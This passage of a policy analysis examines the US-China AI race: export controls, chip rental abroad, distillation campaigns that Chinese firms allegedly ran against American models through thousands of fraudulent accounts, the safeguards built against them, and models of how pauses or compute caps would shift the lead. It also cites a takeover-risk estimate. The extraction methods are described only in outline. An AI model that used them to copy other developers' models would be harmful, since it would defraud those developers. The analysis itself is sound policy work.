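American policy has since changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In September it extended its export blacklist to any subsidiary at least half owned by a listed company. Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries* called this the first major expansion of the list's reach since 1997. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, the administration suspended the change until 10 November 2026 (Swanson,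 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

In January 2026 Washington approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect China's own chip industry. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year and use them for AI. These cards are gaming and design products that fall just under the legal limits.

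Smuggling also continues. One network replaced the Nvidia labels on top AI chips with those of an invented brand, and moved or tried to move chips worth at least $160 million. But enforcement can work. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

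### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies get most of their American computing power by renting it, which until recently was legal. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there to train a model, which they planned to carry home.

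The Commerce Department moved to close this route on 16 November 2026. Under its new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to the combined power of linked data centres, and that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes. The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight chips each, a common number, the engineers were using about three times the limit.

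Sellers now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that reports on the chips. The rule also applies when a Chinese company has a foreign partner train its models, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The rule still has weak points. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products people see. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, could therefore keep renting many chips for that purpose, and outsiders may struggle to tell what the chips are used for. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) adds that the department will judge licence applications case by case, so a future administration, or this one after another summit, could approve many of them without changing the rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese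 companies have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

### What China can make itself

China cannot yet replace these chips with its own. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, a figure that must include chips made in Taiwan for American companies. 80,000 Hours also expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027.

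Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, but it struggles to get them made in large numbers. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In 2025 the AI Futures Project judged that SMIC's process wasted more chips and gave worse performance than TSMC's. Memory may be an even tighter limit. AI chips need a special, very fast kind of memory, which American rules have banned from sale to China since December 2024. Only about 16 percent of the AI chips Huawei made this year used Chinese memory, and the rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

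Chinese hardware is nonetheless improving. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that it had been closing the gap in computing power and data transfer, although major bottlenecks remained. DeepSeek designed its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips, reportedly on Beijing's instructions. But running a finished model is easier than training one. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, American officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, and the company's own report does not name the chips it used.

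### Whether the controls slow China or push it to build its own

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argued that export controls made his company lose the Chinese market and that selling more chips there would keep Chinese developers on American technology. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia can buy from Huawei instead, which gives Huawei revenue and feedback that its engineers can learn from. Nvidia had an obvious financial interest in looser controls. David Sacks, who also pushed to loosen them, held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he shaped policy, according to a New York Times investigation cited by 80,000 Hours. He says ethics officials approved.

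Defenders of the controls point to their existing effect on China. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. Chan told Congress that a shortage of compute holds Chinese laboratories back, but he blamed limited capital as well as the controls. Lifting the controls would therefore not remove the whole American advantage.

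Beijing's response to the H200 weakens Huang's case. When Chinese companies could legally buy a better American chip, their government told them to wait, so it evidently wants self-sufficiency whether or not Washington sells. Because demand exceeds supply, a chip that China does not get also goes to another buyer, usually an American one.

Export controls can slow China now but also encourage it to build a chip industry that later makes them useless. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* warns American policymakers against thinking only of the short term, because nobody knows when the most important AI systems will arrive. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and that strict enforcement that also covered chipmaking equipment could delay its independence until the late 2030s. If the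 decisive period came in 2027 or 2028, as the project's forecasters expect, the controls would have served their purpose by then. If it came in the 2030s, they think China would be in a strong position.

Saif Khan, who helped design the American export controls while in government, wants to bar sales of chipmaking tools to China, as well as chips. His new think tank projects that this could leave China making about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s, as he explains in ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*. DUV machines are an older type of lithography equipment than the ones China already cannot buy. The projection assumes that Chinese engineers do not find a good substitute by then.

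Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* paraphrases a claim by Astral Codex Ten that export policy could leave the American compute advantage anywhere between 30-fold and 1.7-fold. At a growth rate of 13-fold a year, a 30-fold advantage is a lead of 16 months, and a 1.7-fold advantage is a lead of less than three months. Many of the politicians who say that America cannot spare a few months for safety also influence export policy.

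### If China pooled its chips

A national ratio overstates the American lead if China puts its chips into one project and the United States does not. In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, China has 15 percent of the world's advanced compute and puts two-thirds of that, or 10 percent of the world total, into a single national project. American compute stays divided among rival companies, the largest of which has 15 to 20 percent of the world total. The American lead is then between 1.5 and two to one, rather than five to one. At a growth rate of 13-fold a year, that lead amounts to two to three months.

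Parrack's national ratio implies a larger American lead. Suppose the leading American company has a fifth of American compute, and China again pools two-thirds of its own. The American project would then have about 2.7 times as much compute as the Chinese one, a lead of between four and five months. An October article in the Hindustan Times, *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, claims that each of America's tech giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. If so, China would not overtake any of them even by pooling all its chips.

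China may be able to train one excellent model without pooling all its chips. CSIS finds that China has enough chips to match the largest American training runs of early 2025, which used about 100,000, and might keep up as runs grow to several hundred thousand. It would struggle around 2030 if a single run required millions. Heim compares chips to production lines. A company with few of them can still make one flagship product, but not in large quantities.

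Pooling would take away chips that companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance use to serve customers, and engineers would have to combine smuggled Nvidia chips, Huawei chips and others in one system. Beijing also cannot seize the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or Norway. The AI Futures Project's scenario had pooling begin in 2026, but the leading Chinese models still come from competing companies.

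### What happens to the chips during a pause

Factories would keep making chips during a pause in training, and data centres would keep installing them unless their owners cancelled orders. Most owners would probably not cancel during a short pause, because companies also need chips to run the models they already sell. Amazon says it will not have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand this year or next.

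The ratio between the two countries' chip stocks would slowly move towards the ratio of new chips they receive. 80,000 Hours' figures give a rough estimate of the latter. If China makes one unit of computing power for every 50 made on the American side, and gets two of those 50 by buying, smuggling or renting American chips, the split is 48 to three, or 16 to one.

Suppose the United States starts a year-long pause with nine units of computing power and China with one. If the combined stock doubles and the new chips are split 16 to one, the United States finishes with about 18.4 units and China with 1.6. The ratio between them rises from 9 to 11.6, which is worth about one extra month of lead. If American companies halved their orders and China's supply stayed the same, the ratio would fall to 8.6. If American companies instead kept their orders up but Washington loosened its export controls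 so that the new chips were split five to one, it would fall to 6.5. In this example, the change in export policy affects the balance of chips more than the pause does.

The accumulated chips would also make progress more abrupt when a pause ends. Developers could start training on about twice as many chips as before, so the first new models might be much better than the last ones. This stock of available but unused computing power is called an overhang, and it reduces how far a pause sets a country back. If effective compute normally grows 13-fold a year, a year without any training or software progress sets a country back by about nine months instead of 12, because the doubled number of chips makes up for the rest. The same jump would worry people who want the pause for safety, since they would have less time to study each step.

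By the AI Futures Project's estimates, a six-month or one-year pause starting in 2027 would end well before China could make enough advanced chips of its own. A five-year pause would not, and by its end the controls on chips might no longer hold China back. The longer the pause, the more the balance would depend on whether China could still buy chipmaking machines.

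## How China gains from American progress

Chinese models are closer to American ones than China's chips would suggest. By the highest common estimate of the compute ratio, American laboratories should be about 13 months ahead, but the measured gap is four to eight months. Part of the difference probably comes from fast-following, in which a trailing developer saves effort by using what the leader has already built or shown to work. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who keeps pace with much less effort by riding close behind another.

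The size of this benefit matters for a pause, because Chinese developers cannot copy American advances that nobody has made.

### Why distillation saves compute

Most of the debate concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is often legitimate. CNAS (2026) notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and that OpenAI offers business customers tools for it. The dispute is about developers that train on another company's outputs without permission.

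Distillation saves compute because models otherwise learn hard skills mainly through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt a task many times and learn from the attempts that succeed. American companies now use more than half of their compute for such techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of maths problem once in 100 attempts. Its developer has to pay for about 100 attempts to get one correct solution, but would need only about two from a stronger model that succeeds half the time. The weaker model also learns more from a worked solution than from a mark of right or wrong, because it can imitate every step. The follower can pay for just a few good answers because the leader has already paid for the long search that made them possible.

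DeepSeek used distillation to train a small model on 800,000 examples that its own most powerful model had produced. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. Hindustan Times takes these figures from a study published in July in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. The experiment shows that distillation works, but it doesn't show whether China depends on America, because both models were Chinese.

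A developer can also target particular skills by choosing the questions. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviews Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and identifies step-by-step reasoning as the main target. It is the most expensive capability to build and the one where American laboratories lead most clearly.

Distillation can replace only some of a developer's own work. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, argues that distillation shortens the expensive final step from a strong base model to one near the frontier. A Chinese company still has to pretrain the base model on its own or rented chips. The benefit also shrinks as the student model approaches the teacher model's abilities, because there is less left to learn.

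### What Anthropic alleges

Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported distillation campaigns by Chinese companies. In the most detailed report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax. Anthropic said it noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and that when a new Claude model came out, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

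Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gave much larger numbers. All the figures in the table are minimums.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
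| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they cover periods of very different lengths. Alibaba's total is more than 12 times DeepSeek's, but its daily average was less than twice as high, at about 1.6 million exchanges compared with almost 900,000 for DeepSeek.

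The totals also overstate how much training data the companies obtained. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. It accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly using Claude to answer some of their own customers' requests and keeping at least some of the answers for training. Alibaba allegedly also used Claude as a research assistant to help build its training systems. This is another way American models speed up the development of Chinese ones, though it is not distillation.

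Anthropic attributes the campaigns to these companies "with high confidence". No independent investigator has confirmed the figures, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It also wants Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), counts at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. These totals are sums of Anthropic's disclosures from February and June, which SCSP warns are a company's unverified allegations. In the June disclosure, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba. That period partly overlaps with the one for the 151 million, so the two figures should not be added together.

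### How Chinese companies have responded

The accused companies have said little publicly about the details. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the *Global Times* covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters in October. Ahmed reports that several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that distillation explains their progress.

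Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He calls the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He is right that the whole industry uses distillation, but that does not rebut the charge that Alibaba used fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic also accused SenseTime of training on transcripts of Claude's conversations that it had bought from data vendors.

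The White House sided with Anthropic in an April memorandum. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the memorandum is a sign of deeper American unease about China's progress, especially its open-weight models.

### Whether American companies can stop the copying

On 12 October Anthropic announced that distillers were extracting 90 to 99 percent less reasoning data because of new safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. OpenAI tested its own defences by having people try to recover its models' hidden reasoning. Their success rate fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent, according to ChinaTalk.

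These measures might cost Anthropic about 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* ("Anthropic thinks it has found how to protect Claude from its copiers") reports that the company has turned away several trillion tokens of paid traffic (a token is a word or part of one). The filters also block some legitimate customers, though Anthropic puts such errors at under 0.1 percent. The lost revenue makes it less likely that Anthropic is exaggerating the threat, although it could recover some of the money if its cheaper competitors fell behind.

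Anthropic measured the reduction itself, and it cannot count copying that it fails to detect. Even a 99 percent cut might leave distillers with a lot of material. One percent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. The comparison is rough, because one exchange does not necessarily make one useful example.

Hiding a model's reasoning also protects some skills better than others. It does less to protect coding, because Claude has to show customers the software it writes, including customers who want to copy its coding skill. According to ChinaTalk, coding is where China has gained most from American models, and MiniMax and Alibaba both concentrated on it.

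Safeguards at one company can also push distillers towards another. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to copy the cyber skills of its Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's best model, which it considered less well protected. Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long its safeguards will work.

### Proven methods, cheaper data, staff and theft

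Chinese developers would still learn from American ones even if distillation stopped completely. Most simply, they would learn that something can be done. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others put more effort into repeating it. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it from limited public information. Several laboratories also followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own.

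An American product can determine what a Chinese company works on. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites an unnamed source who believes that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. DeepSeek had also considered nuclear fusion and air taxis.

Laboratories that follow the leaders can buy training materials more cheaply. Leading laboratories pay high prices for new datasets and reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic grading. One such task might be to repair a faulty program so that it passes a set of tests. Vendors often sell the same materials more widely months later, at much lower prices. ChinaTalk gives a hypothetical example of two identical laboratories, one of which waits and pays a tenth as much for the same training, leaving it money to spend on something else.

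Ideas also spread through published research, conversations and researchers who change jobs. Epoch AI lists staff moves from laboratories with many chips to those with few as one way methods spread, but nobody has estimated how many months this saves Chinese developers. Researchers and papers also move from China to the United States, so China's net benefit is smaller than the total flow of ideas suggests.

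Theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, would have a more sudden effect. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Distillation takes time and captures only what appears in a model's answers, while stolen weights would give a rival the whole model at once, possibly before its release. The gap between the best models would then be close to zero until the American company trained a better one. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model widely, and would not necessarily know how to build its successor.

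Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns that foreign states could try to steal model weights from AI laboratories, and wants companies and intelligence agencies to work together to protect them. Limits on what customers can see or ask would not help against a spy or hacker inside a company's network.

### How many months China gains

The best-known estimate, from the Institute for Progress, is that distillation recovers about six and a half of the 13 months. According to ChinaTalk, the institute calibrated it on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the gain to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The two figures agree, because at a growth rate of 13-fold a year, a fourfold increase in compute equals ln(4)/ln(13) years of growth, or about six and a half months.

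The main weakness is the evidence used for calibration. DeepSeek distilled its own model and could see all of its reasoning, whereas American companies hide much of their models' reasoning. A small model also has more to learn from a strong teacher than a large Chinese model has to learn from a slightly better American one. Mathematics is also well suited to distillation, because a developer can easily check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

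The fourfold figure is also on the high side given how American companies divide their compute. Suppose a company spends a share f of its compute on reinforcement learning and the rest on pretraining. A follower that got all the results of the reinforcement learning through distillation could put all its own chips into pretraining, and they would go 1/(1 − f) times as far. If f is one half, they go twice as far, which is worth a little over three months. To go four times as far, which is worth six and a half months, f would have to be three quarters. Hindustan Times reports only that the share is "more than half", so the fourfold figure is possible, but distillation would have to replace nearly all of a very large amount of reinforcement learning compute, or help in other ways.

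Saif Khan, the former official who wants to bar sales of chipmaking tools to China, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times puts the present gap at three to six months, so it could grow to almost six to twelve. Khan's estimate is close to the Institute for Progress's conclusion that distillation halves the gap, but the newspaper does not report what he based it on, so it is hard to tell whether the two estimates are independent.

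ChinaTalk thinks China gains somewhat more than six and a half months from fast-following, because fast-following includes more than distillation. It concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without fast-following. That estimate leaves out the two months the article adds elsewhere for unreleased American models. Including them would put China more than 15 months behind, which is longer than the American lead that China's chip shortage is supposed to cause.

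A simpler check is to subtract the measured gap from the lead that chips alone should give. The table does this for two compute ratios, again assuming 13-fold growth a year.

| Compute ratio | Lead expected from chips | Unexplained months, public models only | Unexplained months, unreleased models included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 10 months | 2 to 6 | 0 to 4 |
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 5 to 9 | 3 to 7 |

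At 16 to 1, for example, the expected gap is 13 months and the measured gap is four to eight, a difference of five to nine months.

The unexplained part therefore ranges from zero to nine months. It includes the effect of copying along with everything else that could narrow the gap, such as efficient Chinese engineering and errors in the estimates.

These figures measure China's distance from the frontier, not the share of its progress that comes from America. If a developer has made four years of progress and six and a half months of it came from distillation, that share is about 14 percent.

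### Whether a steady gap is a sign of copying

*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, by the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, argues that Chinese models have trailed American ones by a few months so consistently since early 2025 that repeated copying is the best explanation. But two countries whose compute grows at the same rate would also stay a constant number of months apart without any copying. The gap has also not been very steady. By Epoch AI's scores, it ranged from four to almost nine months in 2025.

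SCSP is also worried about distillation, but its report is more careful. It acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and says that benchmarks cannot separate them from the effects of distillation. SCSP's chart supports this caution, because most of China's catching up came before the distillation campaigns that Anthropic has disclosed. The gap on Epoch AI's index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and OpenAI has complained of it since early 2025, but the published evidence does not cover the period when China gained most.

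### What China contributes itself

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation can improve a model only so much and does not fully explain China's progress. Chinese laboratories also publish innovations that American researchers recognise. For example, DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the data a model stores about the text it has processed, so the model needs less memory to run.

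Some Chinese AI work also helps American companies. The newsletter essay *America First* says that several techniques pioneered in China are now central to the design of American models. Sequoia Capital reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used training data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. ChinaTalk agrees that Chinese ideas spread to America but argues that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones, partly because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments.

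China has the talent to do more original AI research. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree there, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay to work. The share includes many who now work for American companies, and it does not measure how much of China's present progress is original.

### Whether being cut off would help China in the long run

Some Chinese executives think copying holds them back. In July Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese technology outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap with the leader and would make it difficult to surpass them. AI Under Heaven also cites a report that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, so the ban may have had more than one motive.

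AI Under Heaven compares China to the Soviet Union, which ordered its engineers to copy American microchips exactly and remained dependent on American designs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, similarly warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original. If American companies stop distillation, they may push Chinese laboratories to build the research systems needed to take the lead.

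Ending distillation would hurt China at first. Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because of the ban, though ByteDance can withstand this because it earns money elsewhere. Smaller companies that depend on their models for income might not survive a long period with worse ones. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that laboratories short of chips and good data distilled from Claude "just to be fast". Ending distillation would not give them more chips, so working independently might make them more original but not faster.

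### How to measure the dependence

*America First* proposes tracking what share of each new non-American model derives from the public capabilities of American ones. No such figure exists yet. The most direct test would be to train two copies of the same base model, one with outputs from American models and one without, and measure how much extra compute the second needs to match the first. Chinese developers could do this with their real training data, but they have little reason to publish the result. Outsiders could try it with an open-weight Chinese model, though the base model might already have been trained on American outputs.

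Similarity between models is weaker evidence of deliberate distillation. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. But the internet contains a lot of text written by chatbots, and a model can pick up these habits from that text without deliberate distillation.

ByteDance offers a more useful comparison because of its ban on distillation. If it keeps the ban and falls several months behind Chinese competitors that still distil, even after adjusting for differences in their chips, then distillation is probably worth about that many months. If it keeps up with them, the higher estimates of distillation's value are too high.

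The October safeguards could provide another test. If distillation matters as much as the Institute for Progress believes, Chinese models trained after the safeguards should fall further behind. But Washington restricted the renting of chips abroad five weeks later, so if the gap grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

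## What each kind of slowdown would do to the gap

If American companies stopped training better models and Chinese companies carried on at full speed, a seven-month American lead would last seven months. This assumes that Chinese developers would go just as fast with nobody ahead of them, and it covers only one of several ways to slow down.

### A follower that needs no help

Let the leader be G months ahead, counted in months of progress at its normal speed, and let the follower move at that same speed. If the leader drops to a fraction u of its normal speed, it loses 1 − u months of its lead every month. The lead therefore lasts

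G / (1 − u) months.

A seven-month lead would last seven months under a full stop (u = 0), 14 months at half speed and 28 months at three-quarter speed. A three-month stop and then a return to full speed would leave a lead of four months. Estimates of the gap in late 2026 centre on four to eight months, so a full stop might erase it in as little as four months.

China could also change speed. Qian thinks that its engineers, electricity and data, which people often cite as reasons to expect it to accelerate, would not matter much during a slowdown. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. More electricity would not help while chips are short. Chinese-language pages make up only about 1.1 percent of the web, so laboratories in both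 countries pretrain largely on the same Western material.

China may even slow down. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, expected to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but new American limits on renting chips abroad could push it into 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) ("SI" is the broadcaster's term for AI). A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power. Both accounts come from unnamed people and concern products that nobody outside the companies has seen. If they are right and China falls to three quarters of its normal speed, a seven-month American lead would last nine months if American work stopped completely and 28 months if it continued at half speed.

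### A follower that copies

Now suppose that a share d of the follower's speed comes from copying the leader and the rest from its own research. At the usual distance of seven months, it keeps pace. As it gets closer there is less to copy, so let the copied part shrink in proportion to the gap, g. The follower's speed is then

(1 − d) + d × g/7.

If d is one half and the gap has narrowed to 3.5 months, the follower moves at 0.5 + 0.25, or three quarters of its normal speed. The lead now lasts

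(7/d) × ln[(1 − u)/(1 − u − d)] months.

This formula applies only if the follower's own research is faster than the slowed leader's. Otherwise the follower never quite catches up, and the gap settles at 7 × [1 − (1 − u)/d] months.

| Share of China's speed that comes from copying | Full American stop | Half speed | Three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lead lasts 7 months | Lead lasts 14 months | Lead lasts 28 months |
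| 30% | 8 months | 21 months | Gap settles at about 1 month |
| 50% | 10 months | Gap halves about every 10 months | Gap settles at 3.5 months |
| 70% | 12 months | Gap settles at 2 months | Gap settles at 4.5 months |

Copying by the follower makes a modest difference in a full stop, because the follower slows noticeably only when it is close to the leader. Copying matters much more in a partial slowdown, which it can make sustainable for years.

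Nobody has measured the share, but some published estimates imply a value. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the summer of 2026, puts the US lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. With a seven-month lead, the share would be about 70 percent.

Parrack also estimates that a leading American laboratory may do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart at equal capability. China's own research would then supply only 53 percent (1/1.9) of the speed it needs to keep up. The gap has shown no clear trend since early 2025, so the other 47 percent must come from elsewhere, probably from copying. But the 1.9 is a rough estimate, and it may fit the past two years less well than a future in which AI does more of the research.

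The share could also be far lower. If it were 14 percent, which is the figure for distillation alone over four years of progress, a full stop would erase the lead in seven and a half months.

ChinaTalk's December analysis asks what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without American help, which suggests an upper limit on how long the American lead would survive a full stop. China should catch up sooner than that, because it would keep everything it had already copied. A share of about half, and a lead that survives a full stop for about ten months, seems a reasonable middle assumption.

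### Stopping altogether

The AI Futures Project offers four measures that the American government could impose without waiting for China. The simplest is a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models. Companies could use their chips only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. Outside auditors could check this if they had the same access as a senior employee. The project treats the halt as a stopgap until the government has something better ready. It admits that a little progress would continue, because companies could stockpile training data for later and their engineers would go on making existing models cheaper to run.

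The plan addresses fears about China by letting the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. But producing a new model takes time. Suppose American companies need three months to get going again, so they have to resume while they are still three months ahead. With a seven-month lead at the start, they could stop for four months if China did not depend on them at all. If half of China's speed came from copying, they could stop for a little under five months, and even at 70 percent, for only five. China's reliance on copying would prolong the lead most in its final months, which a cautious government would not want to use.

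AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* calls slowing down without a deal "burn the lead". The name fits a full stop. Whether slowing down is worthwhile depends on what researchers do with four or five months, and the project's estimates of the benefit are guesses. As an example, it supposes that going at full speed from automated coding to AI that outperforms the best experts in nearly everything would carry a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. A well-run slowdown that still kept America ahead of China might reduce this to about 40 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent would have much less reason to give up any of the lead.

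### Capping research compute

A cap on research compute keeps the chips running but moves them to other work. In the AI Futures Project's version, companies have to use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, and publish that research's results and nearly all its code. Regulators would not have to decide what counts as safety work, because a company that secretly used those chips to improve its products would have to share the improvements with its competitors. That leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. The project assumes that the published safety work would help capabilities about as much as another 5 percent, so the effective total is 10 percent.

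Suppose a company now uses half its compute to make better models. The cap would reduce that half to a fifth of its present amount. We can work out the effect on the lead in two ways.

ChinaTalk argues that each step up in capability requires multiplying compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, halving it sets a company back by ln(2)/ln(13) years, or about three months. The company then continues at its normal speed.

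Parrack's figures suggest a lasting loss of speed instead. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and AI researchers at once, but research is hard to divide into parallel tasks, so 3.5 times the compute gives only 1.9 times the speed. The square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. If speed scales with the square root of compute, a company that halved its research compute would work at 71 percent of its former speed for as long as the cap lasted.

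| Research compute kept | One-off loss, if progress follows effective compute | Research speed, by the square-root rule | How long a 7-month lead lasts at that speed, without copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.3 months | 87% | 52 months |
| 50% | 3.2 months | 71% | 24 months |
| 20% | 7.5 months | 45% | 13 months |
| 10% | 10.8 months | 32% | 10 months |

The two methods give similar results for the first year. A company limited to half its research compute loses 3.2 months by the first method and 3.5 by the second. After two years, the losses are 3.2 and seven months. The first method underestimates the loss over long periods because better software comes partly from experiments, which also need chips. The second probably overestimates it if the cap is a percentage, because research compute can then grow again as the company buys more chips.

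ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions of this kind would erase a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it. That is convincing for a mild cap, but the AI Futures Project's cap is severe. It would erase the whole lead in about a year if China progressed independently, or in almost three years if half of China's speed came from copying.

Parrack is even more optimistic, arguing that an American laboratory could use twice as much compute for research as its Chinese counterpart, use the rest for safety and security, and still increase its lead. On the square-root rule, the American laboratory would do research 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese one. This would widen the gap if the Chinese laboratory did not copy American work. But American laboratories already have a larger advantage, and the gap is not growing. If copying explains why, slowing from 1.9 to 1.4 times the Chinese speed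 would shrink a seven-month gap until it settled at a little over three months. To increase its lead while using less compute for research, the United States would also have to stop much of the copying.

The timing of a cap also matters. The AI Futures Project wants aggressive pacing to begin at about the point where companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and the members disagree about whether an aggressive slowdown today would do much good. They also criticise their own cap because most of the time it gains comes while models are still relatively weak. They would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety research.

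### Limiting AI's part in AI research

A rule aimed at recursive self-improvement would have more of its effect late. The AI Futures Project's version would let companies use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei's proposed waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days is a milder version of the same idea.

Such a rule slows a company only slightly if AI adds little to research. To use invented numbers, if the newest models make research 1.5 times as fast and nine-month-old models make it 1.25 times as fast, the rule reduces a company's speed by about 17 percent. If the newest models make research ten times as fast and the older ones only three times, the reduction is 70 percent. People who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid can therefore accept the rule and expect to lose little speed, as the project points out. *How Should the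 US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a report from the Institute for Progress, finds evidence of rapid progress towards automated research but says that how much this speeds up research is much less well understood. Nobody can yet reliably estimate how much the rule would slow a company.

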